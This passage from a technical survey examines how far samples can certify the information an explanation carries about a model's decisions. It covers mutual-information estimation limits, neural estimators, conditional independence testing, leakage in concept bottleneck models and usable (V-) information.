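Events too rare to appear in the sample could change the mutual information. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution P and the distribution Q that the two variables would have if they were independent. Suppose a method is given P exactly and N samples from Q. Now replace Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so the divergence between P and the mixture is at most ln N. Yet with probability at least 1/4, N samples from the mixture include no draw from P, and they then look exactly like samples from Q. So a method that must be correct for the mixture can't reliably report more than ln N for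 Q, however large the real divergence is.

When P is also unknown, the proof uses the earlier argument about the rare values of a single variable. Mutual information between discrete variables never exceeds the entropy of either one, so a limit on how much entropy can be proved also limits how much mutual information can be proved. The same limit applies to continuous variables, because their mutual information is the highest value that any division into discrete bins can give.

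Each extra bit under the ceiling takes about 41% more samples. To certify 120 bits, an auditor would need about 10¹⁷.

### When the ceiling matters

A label with 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits. The ceiling is already 18.5 bits at 50 samples, the fewest the theorem covers, so it never limits a guarantee about such a class decision.

Long outputs can carry more information. McAllester and Stratos estimate that an English sentence and its German translation, which average about 20 words, share about 55 bits. For pairs of related news articles, they estimate 120 bits, but no distribution-free method could certify more than 39 bits from the 68,348 pairs they had for training. Internal values can carry even more. Schulz and colleagues calculated an upper bound of up to tens of thousands of bits for the layer they studied.

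The cross-entropy certificate has the same limit. It subtracts a predictor's loss from the output's entropy, which is easy to determine for a yes-or-no answer. For a page of text, the auditor would first have to prove that the entropy is high. The auditor therefore can't prove that an explanation carries, say, 200 bits of the text, but can still prove that it leaves out at most 30, because that requires only an upper bound.

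### How the main estimators go wrong

The theorem limits guarantees, so an estimate can still be accurate when nobody can prove it. Most neural estimators train a network called a critic, T, to give high scores to real pairs (a,b) and low scores to pairs made by shuffling the data. The Donsker-Varadhan bound holds for any critic with bounded scores:

I(A;B) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

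The estimator MINE trains a critic to make the right side as large as possible, but the average of exponentials is hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose one shuffled pair in a million scores 30 and all the others score 0. The logarithm of the true average is then about 16. A sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly miss the rare pair, so the estimated logarithm will be 0 and the mutual information estimate will be 16 nats too high. The MINE paper included a proof that a modest number of samples is enough, but McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in it. After correction, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

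Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that estimates can have high variance even with a perfect critic. For NWJ, a related estimator without the logarithm, the variance with n samples is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats. If an explanation identifies one of 1,000 equally likely classes, e^I is 1,000, and 10,000 samples leave a standard deviation of at least 0.46 bits. With the same number of samples and 29 bits of true information, the standard deviation is at least 318 bits. MINE has the same problem in large samples. Song and Ermon's remedy, SMILE, clips the scores of shuffled pairs so that no single pair can dominate the estimate, which lowers the variance but adds bias.

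Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE give the critic n candidates, one of which is the true partner, and measure how well it picks that one out. Their estimates vary little, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) shows that they can't exceed ln n nats (7 bits for 128 candidates), so they fall far short when the true mutual information is high.

The cap also affects what a network learns when it trains on such an estimate. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, point out that the information shared by successive video frames grows with the number of objects in the scene, but a network needs only a few objects to pick the true next frame out of a random set. It therefore tends to ignore the rest. A developer who trained an explainer of internal states this way could likewise expect explanations that mention a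 few factors and leave out the others.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as H(A) − H(A|B), using a predictor's cross-entropy for each term. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on its entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. If the cross-entropy is 10 bits too high for H(A) and 4 bits too high for H(A|B), the estimate is 6 bits too high. For shuffled article pairs, where the true value should be zero, the method returned −2.4 bits, even though mutual information can't be negative.

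In a test on normally distributed variables with 128 dimensions each, the difference of entropies was nevertheless by far the most accurate (all figures in nats):

| True value | Contrastive | Donsker-Varadhan | NWJ | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 18.4 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 18.4 |
| 106.3 | 4.9 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 104.2 |

These are best cases, since McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings to bring its estimate as close as possible to the known answer, which an auditor wouldn't have. Normal distributions are also easier to model than real text or activations.

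Some errors are detectable even when the true mutual information is unknown. Song and Ermon test whether an estimator gives zero for independent variables, never gives a higher estimate after the data are processed (the data-processing inequality), and gives twice the estimate for two independent copies of a pair as for one. None of the estimators they tried passed every test on images. An estimator that violates the data-processing inequality could assign more information to a summary of an explanation than to the explanation itself. *MIST* (2025), an estimator trained on many datasets whose mutual information is known, also fails the data-processing and independent-copies tests.

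### Data with a simple structure

Mutual information between high-dimensional variables can still be estimated if the dependence between them is simple. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated two 500-dimensional variables by passing ten hidden variables for each through random neural networks. The true mutual information was 4 bits, and their procedure gave a nearly exact estimate, with error bars, from only 256 samples. This result is consistent with the theorem because 4 bits is well under the ceiling and the procedure relies on the data having a simple structure.

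When Abdelaleem and colleagues raised the number of hidden variables to 100 but kept the total mutual information at 4 bits, the estimates recovered only part of it, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden variables, each pair contributed just 0.008 bits, and no reliable estimate was possible at that sample size.

The procedure includes a test for failure. It splits the data into one, two, three, and so on up to ten equal parts, estimates the mutual information on each part, and plots the average against the number of parts. If the points lie close to a straight line, extending the line to zero parts gives an estimate for unlimited data. If they curve, the procedure returns a failure instead of an estimate. It also makes the critic larger until the estimate stops rising.

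For pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only their class, the mutual information estimated from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3 bits. Estimation was harder for small colour photographs in ten classes. The estimate was still rising at around 100,000 samples when the networks were trained from scratch, but it settled quickly at about 3 bits when they were built on a pretrained image network.

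Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an estimate can be wrong even when the line is straight, if the critic is too limited to find the dependence. If the output were encrypted, for instance, the estimate would be near zero on every part of the data, and the line would be straight. The procedure also stops training when the estimate on test data peaks, but reports the estimate on the training data at that point. Its error bars are therefore not equivalent to a confidence interval for a predictor fixed in advance.

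### What defeats the estimators

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared critics with methods based on the distances between neighbouring data points and methods based on diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. No family of methods was best in every setting. Neighbour-distance methods worked best in low dimensions and needed the least computation, but became impractical on raw images. Diffusion-based methods worked best when mutual information was high, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

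Some of the difficulty comes from mutual information itself. If one variable is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the other identifies which of n equal intervals contains it, their mutual information is ln n. A sample with fewer than n points can't include one from every interval, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. Large values are also sensitive to rounding. For two normal variables, a correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats, and an error in the sixth decimal place changes the mutual information substantially. Foresti and colleagues saw estimates level off near 6.56 nats.

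Mutual information is also hard to estimate when most of it comes from rare cases. Suppose an explanation is the same uninformative phrase 99% of the time and otherwise identifies one of a million equally likely internal states. The mutual information is 0.19 nats, nearly all of it from the 1% of cases that contribute 18 nats each. Even if we knew the exact contribution of each sampled case, an estimate from 1,000 samples would have a standard error of 0.06 nats, about 30% of the true value.

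Diffusion methods also have a weakness, because they never train on perfectly clean data and even slight noise can substantially reduce mutual information. For example, two normal variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ have 10 nats of mutual information, but adding independent noise with a millionth of each variable's variance reduces this to 6.6 nats.

Estimates can also change when the data are transformed in a way that leaves the mutual information unchanged. In one comparison with 64 dimensions and a true value of 128 nats, a diffusion method estimated about 100 nats for normally distributed variables, but about 50 after each coordinate was transformed to have a uniform distribution.

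The critics failed completely on raw colour photographs, but their estimates came within 0.03 nats of the true value once a trained network had compressed each photograph to 16 numbers. This agrees with what Abdelaleem and colleagues found with a pretrained image network. Compression can't add information, so a valid lower bound for the compressed data also holds for the originals. But the compressor in this test only had to preserve the class of each image, whereas an auditor studying a network's internal values doesn't know in advance which details to keep.

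Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) show in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* that estimates based on a model's internal values can change when the same run is repeated. In earlier work, they had tested whether a protein language model loses information about complex interactions between positions in a protein faster than information about simple ones. The measured difference was −0.107. When they repeated the run with the same code, data and random seeds, it shrank to −0.017, and its sign depended on how they shuffled the pairs. One individual estimate changed from −0.064 to +0.623 nats. They later reproduced both numbers exactly by running the same program on two machines with different hardware.

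Stable estimates can also be wrong. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues hid a single number in one direction of a space with 5,120 or 4,096 dimensions, added noise, and trained three kinds of critic on 7,352 examples. Each kind gave consistent estimates across training runs, but all three recovered too little of the information. A critic that saw only the component along the correct direction recovered 93% and 99% of it in the two spaces.

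The dependence in this test was as simple as possible, so low-dimensional structure is not enough by itself for accurate estimation. In the synthetic data of Abdelaleem and colleagues, ten hidden variables determined all 500 coordinates, whereas in this test nearly every dimension contained only noise. That may explain the different results, although the two groups also used different training procedures. An auditor would do well to plant a signal of known size in data resembling the real data and check that the estimator finds it.

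### Testing whether anything is left

Informational necessity is the conditional mutual information I(f(X);E|R), where R is again the rest of the input. Testing whether it is zero is a more modest goal than bounding it. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) calculate how many samples it takes to distinguish zero from at least ε when every variable has finitely many values.

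Part of the method swaps the value of E between two samples that have the same value of R. If E provides no further information about the output once R is known, the swapped samples follow the same distribution as the originals. The method therefore needs values of R to repeat, and rare values seldom repeat.

If all three variables have d possible values and ε is fixed, the number of samples needed grows as d^(7/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning the whole distribution would take about d³ samples. For d = 1,000, ignoring constant factors as well, the two figures are roughly 180,000 and a billion.

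R is usually much larger for explanations. Suppose an input has 30 yes-or-no features, the explanation shows ten of them, and the output is yes or no. The formula then gives roughly 30 million samples to detect 0.1 nats, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the input has 50 features and the explanation still shows ten, the formula gives at least 300 billion. These numbers are for the hardest distributions, and an auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs may need far fewer samples.

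If R is continuous, its values never repeat, and the problem cannot be solved without further assumptions. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. According to *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025), every dependent distribution has a conditionally independent counterpart that the test cannot distinguish from it.

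*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) relaxes the requirement so that the false-alarm rate only has to settle at 5% or below as the sample grows, at a speed that can differ between distributions. Even then, no test is guaranteed to eventually detect every dependence. Sutherland constructs a test that always does better than chance and eventually detects any dependence above a chosen threshold, but no single sample size is guaranteed to be enough for every distribution.

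### A billion subsets

Choosing an explanation can require estimating conditional mutual information for a vast number of feature sets. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) describes how to estimate how much information a new feature would add to a set S of features already observed. A generative model draws plausible values for the new feature given S, a predictor gives the output probabilities for each value, and the spread of those predictions measures the information. Both models have to work for every S that might come up, and with 30 features there are about a billion possible sets.

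A single network trained on randomly masked inputs, as in EVAL-X, can replace a billion separate predictors, but it may be much less accurate on some feature sets than on others. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, avoid needing a generative model by estimating conditional mutual information discriminatively. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* skips the estimate and trains a network to select the best next feature. These methods save computation, but the networks' errors still vary across feature sets, and a billion sets are too many to check individually.

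Choosing the highest of many estimates also tends to select one that is too high. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out this problem in studies that report whichever layer of a network scores best. Suppose 1,000 feature sets carry exactly the same information, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.32 bits on average.

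Testing the chosen explanation on fresh data removes this inflation, because the auditor then has to bound only one conditional entropy. But it doesn't show that no smaller explanation would have done as well. Showing this requires a lower bound on the uncertainty that each smaller set leaves about the output, and proving each bound is as hard as proving necessity.

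## What happens to the guarantees when features are continuous?

Continuous features, such as incomes, pixel brightness and the activations inside a network, can take any value in a range. The cross-entropy certificate for sufficiency still works with them, because a predictor can take real numbers as input and the auditor only needs to measure its loss on new cases. Continuous features cause more problems for guarantees that need exact values to recur or that count the bits in a real number, and for attempts to certify necessity.

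### Exact values almost never recur

The Merlin-Arthur bound relies on precision, which an auditor estimates by finding other inputs with the same feature and checking their classes. If a dataset of handwritten digits recorded brightness to ten decimal places, a feature would almost certainly match only the image it came from. Leaving that image out would make the estimate zero divided by zero. If the auditor included it, every feature would get a precision of 1, so the estimate would be meaningless. Even the uninformative patch of sea would get a 1, and the formula would then give the full bit of information about the class.

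Rounding the values helps only if the feature is small. Suppose a feature consists of 32 scores, each rounded to "high" or "low", and the scores are independent with both values equally likely. Any given combination then appears in about one image in 4 billion, but ImageNet has only 1.2 million images.

Turan and colleagues move the adversarial game from pixels to concepts. In their Neural Concept Verifier, a fixed network first turns the image into a list of concept scores. The helpful and adversarial selectors each pick a few concepts, and the classifier receives only those. For photographs, each score is CLIP's measure of how well the image matches a word or phrase from a fixed vocabulary, and each selector picks 32 concepts. For CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, the concepts describe individual objects, and each selector picks 12.

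| Dataset | Completeness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, pixels | Soundness, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 83.3% | 96.31% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.65% | 99.94% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 classes | 96.6% | 98.9% | 99.99% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 classes | 97.6% | 97.9% | 99.88% | 100% |

The comparison on photographs overstates the advantage of concepts over pixels. On CIFAR-100, the pixel version could show only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels (about 3%), whereas each of the 32 concept scores summarises the whole image. On ImageNet, the pixel version could show 1,000 of about 50,000 pixels (about 2%). In the CLEVR-Hans scenes, it could show 9% of the pixels, and the two versions performed almost equally well.

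Precision still has a true value when the concepts are CLIP scores, but exact scores recur too rarely for anyone to estimate it from data. This is another reason why Turan and colleagues compute no information bound for these experiments. They consider the bound easier to evaluate for discrete concepts like those in CLEVR-Hans, though they don't compute it there either.

On ImageNet, the bound would be of little use even if scores did recur. It treats a problem with 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The answer to each question is nearly always no, so its entropy is only 0.011 bits, and the bound is above zero only if precision exceeds 99.9%. The theorem never guarantees a precision higher than completeness, so the bound guarantees nothing for a class with the average completeness of 67%.

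### A real number can carry infinite information

Suppose an input X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a network computes the internal value Z = X/2. If we divide the range of each into ten equal bins, the bin of Z determines the bin of X, so the binned variables share log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. With 1,000 bins they share about 10 bits, and with a million they share about 20. The mutual information I(X;Z) is at least as high as any binned value, and the binned values grow without limit as the number of bins increases, so I(X;Z) is infinite.

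*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses ever finer bins to prove this for deep networks whose input and output are both continuous variables. Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the information between a continuous input and a network's internal values is infinite for almost every choice of weights, if the network uses one of several common activation functions. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, is an exception and can leave the information finite.

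Class decisions don't have this problem because their entropy is finite. But if a credit model outputs a continuous risk score, an explanation that determines the score to within 0.001 still leaves out infinitely many bits, as does an empty explanation. To get a meaningful bound, the auditor has to decide how precisely the explanation should determine the score, for example to the nearest percentage point.

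Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the true figure is finite, but it is no more useful. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a deterministic network can preserve its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its internal values, even if later layers have fewer neurons. If the input is discrete, the amount of information in a layer then doesn't depend on the weights. Amjad and Geiger cite an experiment in which the information equalled the logarithm of the number of examples throughout training. With 10,000 distinct images, that is 13.3 bits, and an auditor could get the same figure for a trained network and one with random weights.

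Adding noise or rounding the values makes the information finite and lets it vary between networks, but the result depends on the amount of noise or the size of the bins. If Z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 3.3 bits of information about Z. Reducing the noise to 0.001 leaves 10 bits. The result also depends on the scale of the activations. If one layer's outputs become ten times larger and the next layer divides them by ten, the network makes the same decisions, but with noise of 0.1 the measured information rises from 3.3 to 6.6 bits.

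These choices have affected research results. According to one theory of deep learning, networks first fit their training data and then compress what they retain about the input. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2019) traces the apparent compression in earlier measurements mainly to the tanh activation function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As activations grow during training, more of them fall into the outermost bins and the measured information drops. This does not happen with linear activations.

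The measured figure describes the network itself only if the noise or rounding is part of the network, so that later layers receive the altered values. If the auditor adds noise just to take the measurement, the figure also reflects the auditor's choice of noise.

### What a score of 0.83 can hide

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of human concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped belly, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The list serves as the explanation, and an overseer can correct a wrong entry and see how the prediction changes. A "hard" model passes on only yes or no for each concept. A "soft" model passes on a score such as 0.83, meant to be the probability that the concept is present. Even rounded to two decimals, a score has about 100 possible values and can carry 6.6 bits, while a yes or no can carry only one.

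Suppose the input is a pair of fair bits, X1 and X2, the only concept is X1, and the label is X2. When X1 is 1, the model gives the concept a score of 0.83 if X2 is 0 and 0.87 if X2 is 1. When X1 is 0, the scores are 0.13 and 0.17. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept predictions are perfectly accurate, but the last digit reveals the label.

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) define leakage as the information that the soft concepts Ĉ carry about the label beyond what the true concepts C carry:

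I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

In the example, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Unlike encoding, which is in the choice of what to show, leakage is in the content of the explanation. An adversary who can only choose which scores to reveal can't expose it, because a score of 0.87 occurs only with a label of 1.

Leakage can arise even if the concept predictor never trains on the label. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* with four clusters of points centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to one of the upper two clusters, and the clusters' labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help to predict the label. But a predictor of the concept is more confident about points farther from the middle. A simple one might give the cluster centres scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and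 0.88, which are enough to identify their labels. In the experiment, a classifier predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from soft scores and 49.5%, about chance, from hard concepts.

They also repeated an earlier test in which a model has to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The data contain no 3s or 4s, so both concepts are false for every image and the model should do no better than chance. It was right 67.3% of the time with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones.

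Hard concepts also discard legitimate uncertainty. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept is clear for points with one label and impossible to determine for points with the other. A score near 0.5 therefore reports the uncertainty accurately, but it also reveals the label. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with hard concepts. The formula counts nearly all of this difference as leakage even though the scores are accurate, so a positive value doesn't prove that a score means something other than the probability of the concept.

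Lockhart and colleagues compromise by running the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each prediction to yes or no, and averaging the answers. Accuracy was 95.2% on the dataset with genuine uncertainty and stayed at chance on the other two tests.

### Measuring leakage, and defending it

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same conditional mutual information by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and soft concepts, then taking the difference between their log losses. Like other differences of cross-entropies, this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and some of the estimates were negative. The estimates were generally lower when less leakage was built into the data, but all the data were synthetic.

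*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures, for each concept, how much more information the concept's score carries about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the label's entropy. A second measure does the same for information about other concepts. Both measures were close to zero for hard models.

To test the measures, they replaced the predicted scores with the true concepts and checked whether the label predictions got worse. In one comparison, two models were each about 99% accurate on both concepts and labels. When given the true concepts, one did as well as a classifier trained on them, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. Both leakage measures were higher for the second model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the label measure and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

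Measuring concepts one at a time can miss information encoded across several scores. Suppose the last digit of one score encodes a random bit and the last digit of another encodes the XOR of that bit and the label. Neither score alone carries any extra information about the label, but together they determine it.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a score to predict its concept does nothing to keep other information out of the score. They penalize the information the score carries about the input once the concept is known, which pushes each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. They also add noise to the scores; without it, this conditional information would usually be infinite.

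*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage can be benign. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage has to ignore useful information. The paper considers leakage benign if it supplies the information the concepts miss and stays separate from the part of the model's representation that changes when someone corrects a concept.

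In one experiment, models identified bird species using 22 concepts. A model that could also use 500 unlabelled values reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to leak very little. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts improved both models' species predictions. The leaky model had been trained with an extra penalty for errors it made when given the true concepts. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights per species, nearly as many as two training runs of the low-leakage model (4.5).

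This is a good argument for using such models, but it doesn't make the 22 concepts a faithful explanation. The unlabelled values account for most of the gain in accuracy, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much hundreds of smaller ones add up to. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, and that partial explanations are still useful. But a hard model's output depends on the input only through the listed concepts, so the list correctly reports what the label prediction depended on, even if the prediction is wrong. It doesn't explain how the model detected the concepts.

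### Why samples alone cannot certify necessity

Without further assumptions, no finite sample can certify that an explanation E is necessary if the rest of the input, R, is continuous.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan exactly when the applicant has missed a payment, which half of applicants have. The explanation E is whether the applicant missed a payment, and R is a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Two different populations could produce the bank's data:

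- In the first, R has nothing to do with missed payments. It leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the decision, so E is necessary.
- In the second, the range of R consists of a trillion tiny intervals. A coin flip has permanently assigned each interval to "missed" or "not missed", and every applicant in that interval has that payment history. R determines the decision, so E is not necessary.

Among 10,000 applicants from the second population, the chance that any two share an interval is about 0.005%. If no two do, each applicant's payment history is the result of a separate coin flip, and the data look exactly like data from the first population. Now take a method that wrongly certifies necessity at most 5% of the time, whatever the population. It can certify necessity in the first population at most 5.005% of the time, even though E is fully necessary there. With a larger sample, the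 same argument works with smaller intervals. (Shah and Peters' result on testing conditional independence is a more general form of this obstacle.)

Full access to the model doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because the model is the same in both and only the population differs. Changing E while holding R fixed changes the decision in both cases. This shows that the model uses E, but not that E adds information beyond R.

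A population like the second one is implausible, so an auditor may reasonably assume it doesn't exist. For example, the auditor could assume that the probability of refusal changes by at most 0.01 when R changes by 0.01. Applicants with similar values of R can then stand in for applicants with the same value. If the auditor divides the range into 100 intervals, each contains about 100 of the 10,000 applicants, enough to see whether decisions vary within it. But three such features give a million combinations of intervals, with an average of one applicant per 100 combinations. The auditor also can't confirm the assumption from the sample, because the second population violates it only at a scale too fine to detect in the sample.

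Rounding R doesn't solve the problem either, because it can remove details that determine the output and so make E look more necessary than it is. In the second population, rounding R to two decimals raises the remaining uncertainty about the decision from 0 bits to almost 1. Rounding is still safe for sufficiency, where a lower bound proved for compressed data also holds for the original data.

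## Does it help to count only the information a reader can use?

Suppose a bank explains each loan decision in a paragraph and then encrypts the paragraph with a fixed key. Each paragraph has exactly one encrypted version, so both versions have the same mutual information with the decision. But an applicant without the key learns nothing from the encrypted version. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference because it measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn, and such a reader could break the cipher.

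Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that reader with a stated class V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(f(X)|E) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees the explanation E, and H_V(f(X)) is the lowest it can reach without E. The drop from one to the other is the V-information, or usable information:

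I_V(E → f(X)) = H_V(f(X)) − H_V(f(X)|E).

The class must include predictors that ignore the evidence, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

### A linear reader and XOR

In the XOR model, a linear reader gets 0 bits from X1 and X2. The reader computes a score s = w₁X1 + w₂X2 + b and gives output 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It needs low scores for the inputs 00 and 11 and high scores for 01 and 10. But the scores in each pair add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, so both pairs have the same average score, m. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so the average loss is at least log₂(1 + e^m) on the first pair and log₂(1 + e^(−m)) on the second. The mean of these two bounds is lowest at m = 0, where it is 1 bit. A reader that ignores the input and always answers "50%" also has a loss of 1 bit, so the linear reader can't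 do better than that.

A reader who can also multiply the two bits gets the full bit of information, because the output equals X1 + X2 − 2·X1·X2 and large enough weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like.

If the explanation also shows the product of X1 and X2, the linear reader gets 1 bit as well, even though the two bits already determine the product. Computing the product creates usable information, just as decrypting a message would. The data-processing inequality therefore fails for V-information, because a restricted reader may not be able to do the processing itself. It still holds for mutual information, which is 1 bit with or without the product.

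Lack of data has a similar effect. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) studies a classifier that estimates the centres of two overlapping clouds of points and assigns each new point to the nearer centre. With unlimited data, the classifier would be optimal and no processing could help. With any finite, balanced training set, projecting the points onto fewer dimensions lowers its error if the projection preserves the difference between the centres. For example, if the points have 1,000 dimensions, each class has ten training points, and an optimal classifier would err 2.3% of the time, the paper's formula gives an error rate of about 30% before a projection onto 100 dimensions and about 10% after it.

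Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring their product is hard, so the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about them. This asymmetry reflects the difficulty of the computation and doesn't show which variable caused the other.

### What a sample can guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove a two-sided guarantee, which mutual information lacks in high dimensions. If every predictor's log probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the V-information measured on N samples differs from the true value by at most

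4·R_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its predictors' losses can match random noise on N samples. For simple classes it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. If the predictors are linear, the bound depends on the norm of the data vectors, not directly on their dimension.

For large networks, the guarantee is usually too loose to be useful. With a yes-or-no output, 10,000 samples and a probability floor of 0.01, the second term is 0.36 bits at 95% confidence. If the network can memorise any labelling of the sample, the first term is about 13 bits, although the quantity in question is at most 1 bit. The theorem also assumes that the auditor finds the best predictor in the class, which ordinary network training doesn't ensure.

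An auditor can still fix one trained network and test it on new cases, which gives the same cross-entropy certificate as before. That certificate already concerns usable information, since it counts only what that network extracted from the explanation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, point out that V-information is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. For a decision with a few possible values, however, it is a lower bound as long as the class includes predictors that can output any fixed probabilities.

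Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that V-information limits the computation a predictor may use but not the computation needed to find it. If the bank that encrypts its loan explanations uses the same key every time, a large enough class of networks includes one with the key built into its weights. The encrypted text is then, by definition, as usable as the plain text, even if no feasible amount of training would find that network. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that puts a single limit on both training and use.

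### What an explanation adds to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend V-information to measure what a representation E adds for a reader who already has a baseline B:

I_V(E → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,E).

Researchers had often scored E and B separately and subtracted one score from the other. This goes wrong when E and B contain different information. For example, if B is X1, E is X2 and the target is their XOR, each scores 0 alone, so the difference is 0. But a nonlinear reader with both gets 1 bit of information about the target, which the conditional measure counts.

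Hewitt and colleagues used linear readers to look for grammatical information inside language models. Their baseline was the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context. In ELMo, an early language model, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. The conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the baseline already supplied. Outside language research, *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) applies the conditional measure, also with linear readers, to what written text adds to a forecast based on past values.

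Conditional V-information also makes necessity easier to certify. In the loan example with two possible populations, an auditor could not tell from any sample whether the rest of the record, R, determined each applicant's payment history through a trillion tiny intervals. But R is useless to a linear reader in both populations, and the explanation adds about one usable bit in both. The auditor can therefore certify from a sample that the explanation is necessary for linear readers. However, an explanation can count as necessary merely because the reader is too weak to find the same information in R.

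### REV: does a rationale add anything to the answer?

A free-text rationale is a short written justification of an answer. One that simply repeats the answer makes the answer perfectly predictable, so it scores well on an ordinary informativeness measure. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) introduced REV, a metric that uses conditional V-information to avoid this. Its baseline is a "vacuous" rationale, a sentence that merges the question with the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh. One fine-tuned T5 language model predicts the answer from the vacuous sentence alone, and a second predicts it from that sentence plus the rationale. The score is the gain in the log probability of the answer.

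The REV paper tested its metric on three sets of questions (ECQA, CoS-E and QuaRTz) and on e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On ECQA, human-written rationales scored 0.79. Rationales that a model wrote after seeing the correct answer scored 0.78, and those it wrote together with its own answer scored 0.58 or 0.56, depending on which came first. Human raters put the four kinds in the same order on 230 questions, while two older metrics based on accuracy reversed the last two. On e-SNLI no kind scored above 0.08, which the paper attributes to rationales that mostly follow a template such as "A implies B".

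REV measures how much a rationale supports the answer it accompanies, whether or not that answer is right. When the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA reasoned in writing before answering common-sense questions, LaMDA's rationales had a higher average REV score than GPT-3's (0.99 versus 0.92), even though LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly (59% versus 77%).

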